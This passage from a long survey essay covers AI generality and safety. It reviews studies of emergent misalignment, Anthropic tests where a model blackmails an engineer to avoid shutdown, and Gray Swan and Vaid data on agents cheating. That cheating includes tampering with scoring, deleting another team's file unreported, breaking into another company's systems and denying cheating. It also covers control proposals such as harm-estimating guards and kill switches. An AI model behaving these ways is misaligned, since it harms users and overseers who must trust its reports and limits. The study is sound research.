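where *r* is the rate before fine-tuning and *r*′ the rate afterwards. The result is the share of the possible deterioration that actually happened. If a model's rate of deception rises from 50% to 70%, for example, Δ is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4.

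Averaged over all behaviours and datasets, Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen's low figure may be due more to the method than to the model, because the fine-tuning adjusted only part of its unusual architecture. Insecure code, the original example, produced an average of 0.00 on Betley's eight questions. It did make the models more discriminatory, with a Δ of 0.18, which those questions did not detect. The best-known version of the effect therefore did not appear in these models with this training recipe, although other datasets had large effects on most of them.

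The same study gives more direct evidence that fine-tuning on one subject need not make a model narrow. Domingues and colleagues tested the eight models on science questions, school mathematics and following instructions. For six of them, the average score changed by no more than 1.7 percentage points. The other two lost about six or seven points, which may explain part of their bad behaviour, but even they were far from specialists.

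*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical, reporting that the effect is real but brittle. At first, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but this depended largely on a difference in length between the good and bad responses. With that difference removed, models could switch repeatedly between misaligned and aligned behaviour.

### Good training that does not spread

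Anthropic found that training a model on a few thousand good examples often fails to improve its behaviour in general, even though a few thousand bad ones can spoil it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) uses tests in which a model faces a fictional dilemma. In one, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail.

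The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in the tests, in which the assistant behaved well. Misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits of other situations. Kutasov and colleagues regard this as risky because it makes the problem harder to detect with the test without doing much to solve it.

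A very different dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, matched the improvement from the large set of dilemmas with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The resulting model also did better in an audit. In one experiment, fictional stories about well-behaved AI and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act) together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail.

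Such successes have not solved the problem. Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works on interpretability at Anthropic, studying what happens inside models.

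### Why both findings can hold

A set of training examples doesn't determine what a model learns, because many different internal changes would produce the same answers. Training probably favours the smallest change. When the examples contain hidden sabotage, that may be to strengthen a malicious character the model already represents. When the examples are thousands of similar dilemmas, it may be to form a habit of declining an obvious temptation, which doesn't help in a situation that looks different. Examples that give reasons are harder to match with such a shortcut. Kutasov and colleagues suspect this is why the advice worked, though they admit they don't fully understand their results.

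People also judge the two kinds of training by different standards, even when both spread equally far. Suppose each carries over to one in five unfamiliar situations. A model that never misbehaved would, after being trained to sabotage, misbehave in 20% of those situations, which is alarming. If a model already misbehaved in 10% of them, training it to behave well would lower the rate only to 8%, which is disappointing.

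Context also affects how often the misalignment appears. Betley and colleagues got more misaligned answers when they asked for replies as Python code, which resembled the training examples. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three common remedies: mixing in harmless data, training on good behaviour afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training examples. With each remedy, a model could look well behaved in standard tests but still show broad misalignment in particular contexts. The same model can therefore seem well behaved or broadly misaligned, depending on how somebody asks the question.

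A company will have difficulty making a narrow product by fine-tuning a general model, because fine-tuning has unpredictable effects on behaviour and removes little of what the model knows. A general model given extra training in contract law may still know a lot about viruses.

### Why some narrow skills need broad training

The obvious alternative is to train a model from scratch on one subject. This worked for AlphaFold, but Michaud and colleagues show that it can fail when a skill builds on simpler ones.

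They used an artificial task about odd and even numbers. A network receives a string of ones and zeros and has to say whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Extra "control" digits indicate which positions count, but the network has to work out the connection from examples. In a small version with six digits, the first control digit might select positions 1 to 3 and the second positions 4 to 6. For the string 111011, the answers are:

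| Control digits switched on | Positions that count | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 to 3 | 3 | Odd |
| Second | 4 to 6 | 2 | Even |
| Both | 1 to 6 | 5 | Odd |

A network that can do the first two tasks can easily learn the third, because an odd number plus an even number is always odd. Otherwise, it has to discover all six positions at once, because counting only five of them is no more accurate than a coin toss.

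The real experiment used 64 digits. Four simple tasks depended on four digits each, and the combined task depended on all 16. There are 635,376 ways to choose four positions out of 64, and about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. These counts are a rough guide to how much harder the combined task is to learn directly, since networks don't try the choices one by one.

When the training data included the simple tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined task within two billion examples. None of the 40 networks trained only on the combined task learned it, although each round of training included just as many examples of that task. The successful networks probably computed the four simple answers in their first layer and combined them in the second.

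Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and point out that driverless cars don't need to learn from a large body of text. It is unknown how many valuable skills resemble the toy task. If advanced mathematics is one of them, a developer might need to teach a model many other things as well.

### Cutting a general model down

When a skill needs broad training, a developer could train a general model and then remove everything else by pruning. The developer switches off one part of the network at a time, measures how much worse the model gets at the intended task, and deletes the parts that matter least. A short period of further training then repairs some of the damage.

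Pruning is difficult when skills share neurons, the small computing units in a network. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of odd-and-even tasks, then tried to prune them so that only one skill remained. The two skills were often entangled. Even when the researchers pruned as much as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little more training could often bring back part of the unwanted one. The degree of entanglement varied considerably between networks that differed only in their random starting points.

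They got a cleaner separation by continuing to train on the wanted task with an added penalty,

*R* = Σ √(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + …),

where the *w*s are the strengths of one neuron's connections and the sum runs over all neurons. A neuron with two connections of strength 3 and 4 adds 5 to the penalty, and one with no active connections adds nothing. Training therefore tends to shut down whole neurons that the task doesn't need. In the toy networks, this removed the unwanted skill so thoroughly that the researchers could not recover it at any level of pruning.

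Michaud and colleagues also compared pruning with training a small model from scratch and with distillation, in which the small model imitates a large one. They tested all three on recognising handwritten even digits and on predicting Python code. For the Python task, they pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model from Meta. For a given size and amount of new data, the pruned models did best on both tasks. This comparison leaves out the resources needed to train the general model, so pruning is mainly advantageous for someone who already has one.

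The Python experiment also showed how widely a skill can be spread through a model. Deleting parts at random worked about as well, after some retraining, as deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python, so the method for choosing parts had evidently not found a set of "Python neurons" to keep.

The researchers did not test what else the pruned language models could still do, which is the most important measurement for safety. A smaller model that writes good Python might have lost its knowledge of chemistry, or it might have kept enough to be dangerous. The results show that pruning can be an efficient way to make a small specialist model, but the evidence that it can remove other skills comes only from the toy networks.

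### Leaving things out of the training data

Developers can also remove a subject from a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text about potentially dangerous biology before training a set of language models. The models kept their other abilities and were much harder to retrain for dangerous biology than models with safeguards added afterwards. But they could still use dangerous information placed in the prompt, so a search engine could supply some of what the filter had removed.

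Anthropic has studied a related approach in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). The method confines knowledge with both helpful and harmful uses to separate modules, which a developer can switch on or off. A vetted laboratory could use a model with the biology module while the public used the same model without it. Filtering is more permanent, because the developer's copy of a modular model still contains the dangerous knowledge.

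Neither method produces a specialised model. A language model with no knowledge of viruses can still write code, give legal advice and operate a browser. Filtering removes a particular danger from a general model, which may be all a developer wants, but it does little to reduce the risk of losing control of the model.

### Narrow by construction, by removal or by instruction

A product that does only one job may be narrow in three different ways. The table lists them from strongest assurance to weakest.

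| Kind of narrowness | How developers achieve it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| By construction | Train the model only on its own field | Some skills may be hard to learn without broader training |
| By removal | Prune a general model or make it unlearn other skills | Parts of the unwanted skills may survive |
| By instruction | Tell or fine-tune a general model to stay on one subject | The other skills are still there |

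Building a model to be narrow from the start comes first because nobody has to find and delete a skill the model never learned. But it gives no protection against dangers within the model's own field, as the toxic-molecule experiment showed.

Removal is harder to verify, because a model that fails a test may have lost the skill or may still have it in dormant form. Michaud and colleagues' experiment suggests a way to tell. They retrained the pruned networks for just 1,000 steps, too few to learn the combined task from scratch, so any skill that came back must have partly survived. An evaluator could similarly retrain a pruned language model and compare how much training it needs to regain a dangerous skill with how much a model that never had the skill needs to learn it. The removal is more complete the closer these two amounts are.

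Instructing a general model to stick to one task gives the least assurance that it will. Although it may look as narrow as AlphaFold, a medical chatbot that declines to discuss anything else stays within its limits only as long as it follows its instructions. A cleverly worded request or further fine-tuning may be enough to make it stop following them.

Removing abilities from a general model may not produce a specialist as strong as the best general models. That depends on how general models work, and Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. If a general model is mostly a large collection of separate skills, developers should in principle be able to extract the few they want. If it instead applies a single method to everything, an equally strong specialist may need that method too, and only its knowledge would then be narrow.

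## The "Keep the Future Human" proposal and the dispute over autonomous general systems

Since it is hard to make a capable general model narrow, a developer might leave it general and limit something else, such as its freedom to act. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes rules that would push companies towards this trade-off. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, but the essay gives his own views.

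### One property, two or three

Aguirre treats AGI as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence (skill at cognitive tasks). In his view, AI with a high level of only one is usually manageable, while AI with two needs much more care. He argues that nobody should build AI with all three until people know how to keep it under control.

| System | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
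| Auction-bidding bot | Autonomy | Generality and great ability |
| Small language model | Generality | Autonomy and great ability |
| AlphaGo | Intelligence, at Go | Generality; people can also control it easily |

AlphaGo's place in the table is debatable, because it picks its own moves and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated it fairly autonomous. Aguirre calls it "very controllable", probably because its moves can affect very little.

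Some systems have two of the properties. Aguirre counts MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned several board and video games without being given the rules, as both general and intelligent. He counts driverless cars as autonomous but not general. He doesn't rate their intelligence. His standard for it is human-expert performance at whatever a system does best, and Waymo's safety record suggests that its cars may meet that standard.

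Aguirre worries most about the combination because people are so effective by virtue of having it, and AI that had it could let a company replace them altogether. He compares controlling superintelligence to running a company in which everyone else works a hundred times as fast as the chief executive. He accepts that autonomous, general AI at roughly human level might be manageable, since people are. But he doesn't expect it to stay at that level, because companies would compete to improve it and it could help to improve itself. Anyone who doubts this will find the case for stopping at AGI weaker, although Aguirre also fears mass unemployment, concentrated power and war between states racing to build it, none of which requires AI to escape human control.

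He calls the permitted systems "Tool AI" and compares their dangers to those of a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger. He would put an expert AI for virology under stricter rules than its lack of autonomy and generality alone would require. The toxic-molecule experiment is a good reason for that exception.

### Compute caps, liability and safety cases

Aguirre would ban any model that took more than 10^27 FLOP to train, a hundred times the limit that PauseAI and the EU share. He would also limit a system's running speed to 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly what 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do. He intends the speed limit to stop AI from operating too fast for people to keep up. Developers would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second. Governments could lower the caps as algorithms improve, or raise them if developers could prove that larger systems were safe.

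Below the caps, the rules would depend on how many of the three properties a system has to a "strong" degree.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong in none | No requirement | No requirement |
| 1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Register with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
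| 3 | Strong in all three | Get a safety and security plan approved | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| 4 | Above either compute cap | Banned | Banned |

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. Aguirre wants a guarantee to consist of a probability of failure and a justification for it, as in aviation. Ideally, the justification would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. Programmers can prove such things about short programs but not yet about a large language model. The third tier would therefore amount to a ban for now, and Aguirre hopes companies will respond by not building AGI.

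New regulators would take years to set up, so Aguirre would start with liability. If an AI agent caused $100 million of damage although its developer had taken every reasonable precaution, the victims might get nothing under ordinary fault-based rules. Under the strict liability he proposes for systems with all three properties, the developer would have to pay. Liability would also be "joint and several", so victims could claim the full amount from any responsible company, and the companies would have to divide the cost among themselves. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and could face criminal charges in the worst cases.

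A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive, demonstrably safe or small. To count as passive, a system must have very little ability to act by itself even after modest modification, which would exclude a chatbot that anyone could turn into an agent with a little extra software.

The exemption for small systems is the weakest part of the plan. Aguirre would set its limit at least ten times below the caps, so at 10^26 FLOP or less. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so a limit at that level might exempt some of the most capable models in the world from strict liability. Aguirre's accounting would put a few of them over the limit because, unlike the European Commission's, it counts the compute used to train any larger model that a smaller one learned from. But the figures he chose in 2025 would still need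 to come down.

### Two other ways to limit AI

Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 pause letter, favours a "Scientist AI" that would be general and highly intelligent but have very little ability to act and no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), who propose the design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, think dangerous agency requires all three ingredients of an agent: intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals.

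It would have two parts. A world model proposes theories that explain the available data and judges how probable each one is. An inference machine then uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer *Y* to a question *X* is true:

P(*Y* given *X*) = Σ P(*T*) × P(*Y* given *X* and *T*),

where the sum runs over the theories *T*. In an invented example, the data give a 70% chance that a drug works and a 30% chance that patients were recovering anyway. The next patient has a 90% chance of recovery if the first theory is right and 50% if the second is. The system would answer 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 78%.

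A Scientist AI with perfect training would have only one correct number to give, so it could not steer its users by choosing among replies, as a chatbot can with flattering or misleading ones. A prediction can still change what happens, for instance if an election forecast affects how people vote. Bengio and colleagues would therefore ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI does not exist or has no influence.

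They would also use the Scientist AI to supervise agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if it was too high. The guard would have to be at least as capable as the agent, so the plan requires very powerful general AI. In the short term, they would build the guard by fine-tuning an existing frontier model, which offers weaker assurance than training a new kind of system from scratch.

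Bengio and colleagues admit that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. A user could also ask how to make a weapon. The design is meant to prevent accidental loss of control and leaves misuse to filters, security and law.

A third proposal would limit only autonomy. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes five levels of autonomy, based on how much of a program the model controls.

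| Level | What the model controls |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing beyond its own answer |
| Router | Which of several paths the program takes |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and what to enter into it |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next and when to stop |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, because it writes and runs new code |

They argue that the risks to people grow as users give up control. An agent with access to a bank account can empty it, and a criminal who hijacks an agent can obtain any private information the agent can access. They accept the first four levels, in which people still decide what the system can do, and oppose only the last.

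The top level is harder to identify than it looks. GPT-6 Astra wrote and ran its own programs to find a way through a maze in ARC-AGI-3. This matches the last row of the table, but it was harmless. Mitchell and colleagues avoid this result elsewhere in the paper by defining full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". Under that definition, their rule permits a coding agent as long as its environment is actually sealed.

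### The case for general systems that act

OpenAI's Dots are general agents that people already use within ChatGPT to browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts they connect. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for $100-a-month subscribers and opened them to $20 subscribers on 2 December. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

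Autonomous agents are attractive because nobody has to supervise their work. A dot, one of OpenAI's always-on AI agents, can keep working after the user has closed the app, for example by watching for an increase in the internet bill (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). If a task took 200 actions and the user needed ten seconds to approve each one, approval alone would take more than half an hour, and most people would rather do the job themselves.

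People cannot supervise many agents working quickly. If OpenAI's 10,000 agents had each taken one action a minute during their 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, reviewers would have had about 53 million actions to check. Mathematicians could skip that review because Lean can check the finished proof. There is no equivalent check for emails or purchases, so fast agents are easier to justify in mathematics than in those tasks.

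General agents can also do tasks that nobody planned for. A general model can compare the price of a television with last month's, read a shop's policy and write to customer service, while no company is likely to build a specialised product that does all three. But nobody will have tested that combination, so its failure rate is unknown.

Another argument is that general systems are better at understanding what people mean. A simple program told to minimise the internet bill might cancel the connection, whereas a language model can take into account why people pay for it. Aguirre concedes that language models have enough common sense to avoid foolish moral mistakes, and that driving safely takes a lot of knowledge about the world. But a system can understand a request and still not carry it out as intended. Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to the law, where people who understand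 a rule still look for loopholes.

Competition makes general agents hard to give up. Meta's Muse and the startup Instinct offer similar assistants, so a company that refused to sell one could lose customers. Governments also fear falling behind, especially in military technology. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion. They consider the race dangerous and think it favours more autonomous systems, whether or not those systems are safe. Although competition explains why a single company or country might not want to stop, it doesn't show that everyone would be better off if all of them continued.

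Finally, developers and outside testers can concentrate their safety work on a few general models. In Epoch AI's survey of biology models, nearly all the leading language models had documented safeguards, but very few of the other models did. Fixing a general model also improves every product that uses it, though a flaw in the model affects all of those products at once.

Together, these arguments make a strong case for general agents, but a weaker one for agents that nobody controls. In the refund example, the agent would still be useful if the user had to approve the request, and an agent can watch a bill without being able to spend money. Mitchell and colleagues "find no clear benefit" in full autonomy, and OpenAI's household examples don't obviously refute them. They also remarked in early 2025 that companies had held back from releasing agents that could buy things autonomously. OpenAI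 has since moved part of the way towards such agents. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that a dot can complete purchases with the user's approval and sign in to websites with stored passwords.

The three proposals would treat such a product differently.

| Proposal | What it gives up | What it keeps | A dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Strong autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system | Systems with one or two of these | Allowed if its abilities are limited |
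| Bengio and colleagues | Goals and most of the ability to act | Generality and intelligence, even beyond human level | Not a Scientist AI, but could have one as its guard |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Full autonomy | General agents under some human control | Allowed unless it can run new code without limits |

Aguirre's answer is the least stable of the three. He says a "capable and trustworthy but limited personal assistant" should face lower liability, and a dot that watches bills seems to fit that description. But according to Forlini, OpenAI routes a dot's tasks to different models, and the most powerful of these can do far more than pay bills. An update could move the same product from his second tier to his third without the user seeing any change.

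Aguirre believes that people would lose "surprisingly little" by giving up AGI, because tools such as AlphaFold can speed up research while people stay in charge. He accepts that cures for some diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He argues that society can build AGI later if it proves safe, but cannot undo a catastrophe. This is a good argument for humanity as a whole, though a weak one for someone who will die before the delayed cure arrives.

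### Keeping AI a tool without drastic measures

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people can keep AI under control without bans or technical breakthroughs. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but took decades to do so. They expect AI to become much more capable, and they think it is important to prevent capable systems from acquiring power, meaning the ability to change their surroundings.

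They don't want people to approve every action, because the person would either approve everything without looking or lose out to a competitor with fewer checks. They prefer methods that engineers already use:

- audits before and during use, and monitoring that calls in a person when something unusual happens;
- circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety limit;
- "least privilege", which gives each system only the access it needs for its task;
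- actions that people can reverse.

A dot could follow the same principles. It might be able to read a bill but not pay it, or have to wait a day before sending an important email. Stored passwords make least privilege harder to maintain, because a password usually gives access to an entire account.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that safety can help companies compete. Waymo developed its driverless cars cautiously and came to lead the industry, while Cruise lost its licence after taking more risks and Uber had to sell its driverless-car unit. When companies compete by cutting corners, as American meatpackers and steamboat operators once did, regulation can make them bear the cost. The essay therefore treats AI arms races as a problem for each industry's regulators. It explicitly excludes military AI.

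This confidence was tested in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a security test went beyond it and broke into another company's systems, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The agents obtained access that nobody had meant to give them, which Narayanan and Kapoor's essay relies on people to prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that ordinary security measures might have stopped the break-in and that companies will learn from it. The break-in is therefore stronger evidence against trusting developers to apply controls well without outside pressure than against the controls themselves.

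The essay's optimism also depends on a prediction that AI will far surpass people in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. Mathematics now looks like one of those tasks. The essay makes specific predictions about only two areas, political forecasting and persuading people to act against their own interests, and the mathematical results don't bear on either. But its argument is less reassuring if there are many tasks in which AI far surpasses people.

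### What cheating rates say about generality

Measurements published by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026 suggest that general models differ in how trustworthy they are. If generality itself made AI untrustworthy, they should all be about equally untrustworthy. The company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with results for 20 models. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each version five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, achieving a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

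| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All of these are general models that worked as agents on the same scenarios, so generality can't explain why one cheated nearly 80 times as often as another. Neither can the degree of autonomy, if the set-up was the same for each. Training is a more likely explanation, particularly as Google's own models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%. More capable models don't always cheat more, since GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable and had the lowest rate.

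The test included no specialised systems, so it can't show whether they would cheat less. Narrow systems can cheat too. In 2016, OpenAI described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game by circling a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, which earned more points than finishing the race. Breadth and access may not make a system dishonest, but they increase the damage its dishonesty can do. The boat-racing program could only ruin a game, while a general agent with access to a company's files can delete another team's work.

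A low score also doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in a July study. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Even a cheating rate of 0.8% would give an agent a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 everyday tasks, if that rate applied independently to each task, which is far from certain.

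An AI agent's behaviour also depends on the agents around it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A model that scores well alone may therefore behave much worse in a team, which is how companies increasingly use agents.

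Some of this cheating is trivial in itself, but according to a headline quotation in Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, it suggests worse problems "in settings where the stakes are higher". InternetUA mentions supporting research by Anthropic from August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

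These results give reasons both for and against Aguirre's proposal. They suggest that developers can make general agents far more trustworthy, so a rule that treats all such agents alike would miss an important difference. But they also show how many companies have not done so, and his liability rules would give those companies a financial reason to improve their agents.

### Can the law define "general", and would rivals comply?

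Aguirre's rules need a legal definition of "general", which PauseAI declined to give. He defines a general system as one that has a wide scope of application, succeeds at tasks nobody specifically trained it for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. He lists GPT-4 and MuZero as examples, and AlphaFold, driverless cars and image generators as systems that don't qualify.

People could reasonably disagree about whether some systems are general. The European Commission says that a model for playing chess or video games is not general-purpose, but Aguirre calls MuZero strongly general. They also differ on some image generators. A company with a borderline product would have a strong incentive to use the definition that suited it.

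Aguirre replies by proposing precise rules for the ban and flexible ones for everything else. The ban depends only on computation, which regulators can count, so nobody would have to decide whether a model above the cap was general. Below the cap, a developer that wanted lighter treatment would have to show that its system was narrow, weak or passive, so uncertainty would count against the developer instead of the public. Courts already make similar judgments about "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as transporting explosives, without a complete list of them. This is a reasonable answer, although the first companies to face such a court would find it hard to predict the ruling.

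The other common objection is that rivals would ignore the rules and get ahead. Under Aguirre's plan, the United States would first pause training runs above 10^27 FLOP and ask other countries to do the same. If they refused, it could lift the pause. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate a treaty, with an agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Countries outside the treaty would have trouble buying the best chips.

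He thinks such a treaty would be enforceable because so few companies can make the hardware. Only ASML, a Dutch firm, builds the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of the chips. The chips could also help to enforce the limits if they were designed to stop working unless a regulator regularly renewed their licence, or to connect only to chips in an approved group. An inspector could check where a chip was by timing its reply to a coded message. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within a millisecond can't be more than about 150 kilometres away.

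Aguirre acknowledges that better algorithms would gradually weaken his caps, as they would any fixed compute threshold. He cites a study in which the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. He sees the caps as a way to gain time and expects governments to tighten them or eventually replace them with rules based on capability.

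His deeper reply is that no country would win the race, because nobody could control a superintelligence once it existed. A government that believed this would have good reason to stop even if its rivals didn't, but one that thought it could control a superintelligence would still be tempted to cheat. The treaty would therefore depend on inspections as well as persuasion.

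## Drexler's plan for many specialised services, and the claim that tools become agents

Aguirre's treaty would have to stop companies from building something they want, but Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued that they had little reason to want it. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of task-focused systems that together could do anything a single general agent could, with less risk. Drexler wrote the report at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, after AI safety researchers had argued for years over whether advanced AI could remain a tool.

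### General ability without a general agent

A service, in Drexler's sense, does a particular task with limited time and resources. It can have broad knowledge without having goals beyond that task. His standard example is translation. A translation system may need to know a lot about history, chemistry and psychology, but planning for the future doesn't help it translate. If developers train it to be efficient as well as accurate, they will tend to eliminate any computation that doesn't improve the translation.

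The collection becomes general because some services develop new ones. Suppose a port wants to predict which ships will arrive late, which no existing service can do. Development services would clarify the request, propose a design, train a model, test it and monitor it in use. The port would get a new service without any system rewriting itself. Drexler still expects AI to improve AI very quickly in this way. He writes that the "C" in his abbreviation, CAIS, is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI.

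He also separates learning from use. A maker of driverless cars can collect experience from its whole fleet, train new software centrally and test it before any car receives it. A fleet of *N* cars gathers a given amount of experience in 1/*N* of the time one car would need. A car that learned by itself would improve more slowly and could change in untested ways.

### Designing a cancer drug

Drexler quotes a warning from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. He replies that biomedical research involves many different tasks, and that no sensible person would give them all to one system as a single goal. The table applies his ideas to an invented project to develop a drug that blocks a protein tumours need.

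| Stage | What the services do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Discuss the aim in ordinary language and write a brief | Which disease to work on, and the budget |
| Specification | Turn the brief into measurable requirements, such as how tightly the drug must attach | Whether the requirements are right |
| Design | Predict the protein's shape, propose molecules, score them and repeat | Nothing while the loop runs |
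| Criticism | Search the best designs for toxicity and other flaws, in competition with each other | Which few molecules to make |
| Laboratory | Plan experiments and operate the equipment | Whether to test on animals |
| Trials | Draft a trial plan and list its risks | Regulators decide whether it may start, and patients whether to join |
| Use | Look for unexpected side effects | Doctors decide whom to treat, and regulators whether to withdraw the drug |

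The design services can score millions of molecules without human approval, because they only produce a list. People decide whether the project should spend money, experiment on a living creature or treat a patient, and the law often requires them to. Drexler would also train models to predict what people approve and disapprove of, then use them to show reviewers which parts of a plan people would probably object to.

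This arrangement doesn't prevent misuse, because someone could run the design stage with the scoring reversed, as the toxic-molecule experiment showed. Drexler accepts that his services could help people who intend harm, and hopes other services will help detect such people.

Drexler thinks people will keep making the larger decisions even under competitive pressure. A person is too slow to aim a defensive missile or trade shares within milliseconds, so AI will control such tactical actions. Strategic decisions usually allow more time, and a system that can make an excellent decision can instead suggest several excellent options. A leader in a hurry could still choose one in seconds.

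### The 2012 dispute over tool AI

The term "tool AI", which Aguirre also uses, apparently goes back to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In May 2012, he criticised the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent. A forum user reposted this part of his critique as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

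Karnofsky based his idea of a tool on Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the user the best one. He described tools and agents as two-step programs. Both first calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given their data. A tool then explains that action to the user, while an agent carries it out. If programmers can separate the steps, they can leave out the instruction to act. If a tool needed more data, it could list what to collect and why, and people could let it collect some kinds by itself once that had proved safe.

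Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that such a reckless developer would ignore any theory of how to make agents friendly, so the right response was security measures to stop the agent's launch.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, answered a month later in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He accepted that a planning tool might be the best design, but argued that it was neither simple nor obviously safe. A tool can't score every possible plan for a hard problem. It has to search for promising ones, so its recommendations depend on how it searches as well as on what the user asked for.

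People may also be unable to check a tool's result. When a chess computer recommends a pawn move, the full justification for the move is a tree of billions of positions. Yudkowsky wrote that if a tool claimed a certain DNA sequence would produce a protein that cured cancer, people couldn't even verify how the protein would fold.

Telling the tool to consider how users will react creates another danger. Yudkowsky borrowed an example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The tool predicts that telling the patient they will soon die of it will drive them to suicide, which would end the disease at no cost. It therefore displays that prognosis, which is true, and does nothing else.

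The protein example now supports Drexler. AlphaFold, an independent system, can predict how a proposed protein will fold, and laboratory tests and trials can show whether the protein works. People can therefore check much of a plan that no single person fully understands, if they can divide it into testable parts. A plan to win an election or run a company is much harder to divide this way.

Yudkowsky also argued that most software acts without making suggestions first. A computer rearranges its memory without the user's approval, and a car adjusts its own fuel mix. He thought programs that wait for human input were the exception, used only where that input is worth the delay.

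### Do customers prefer agents?

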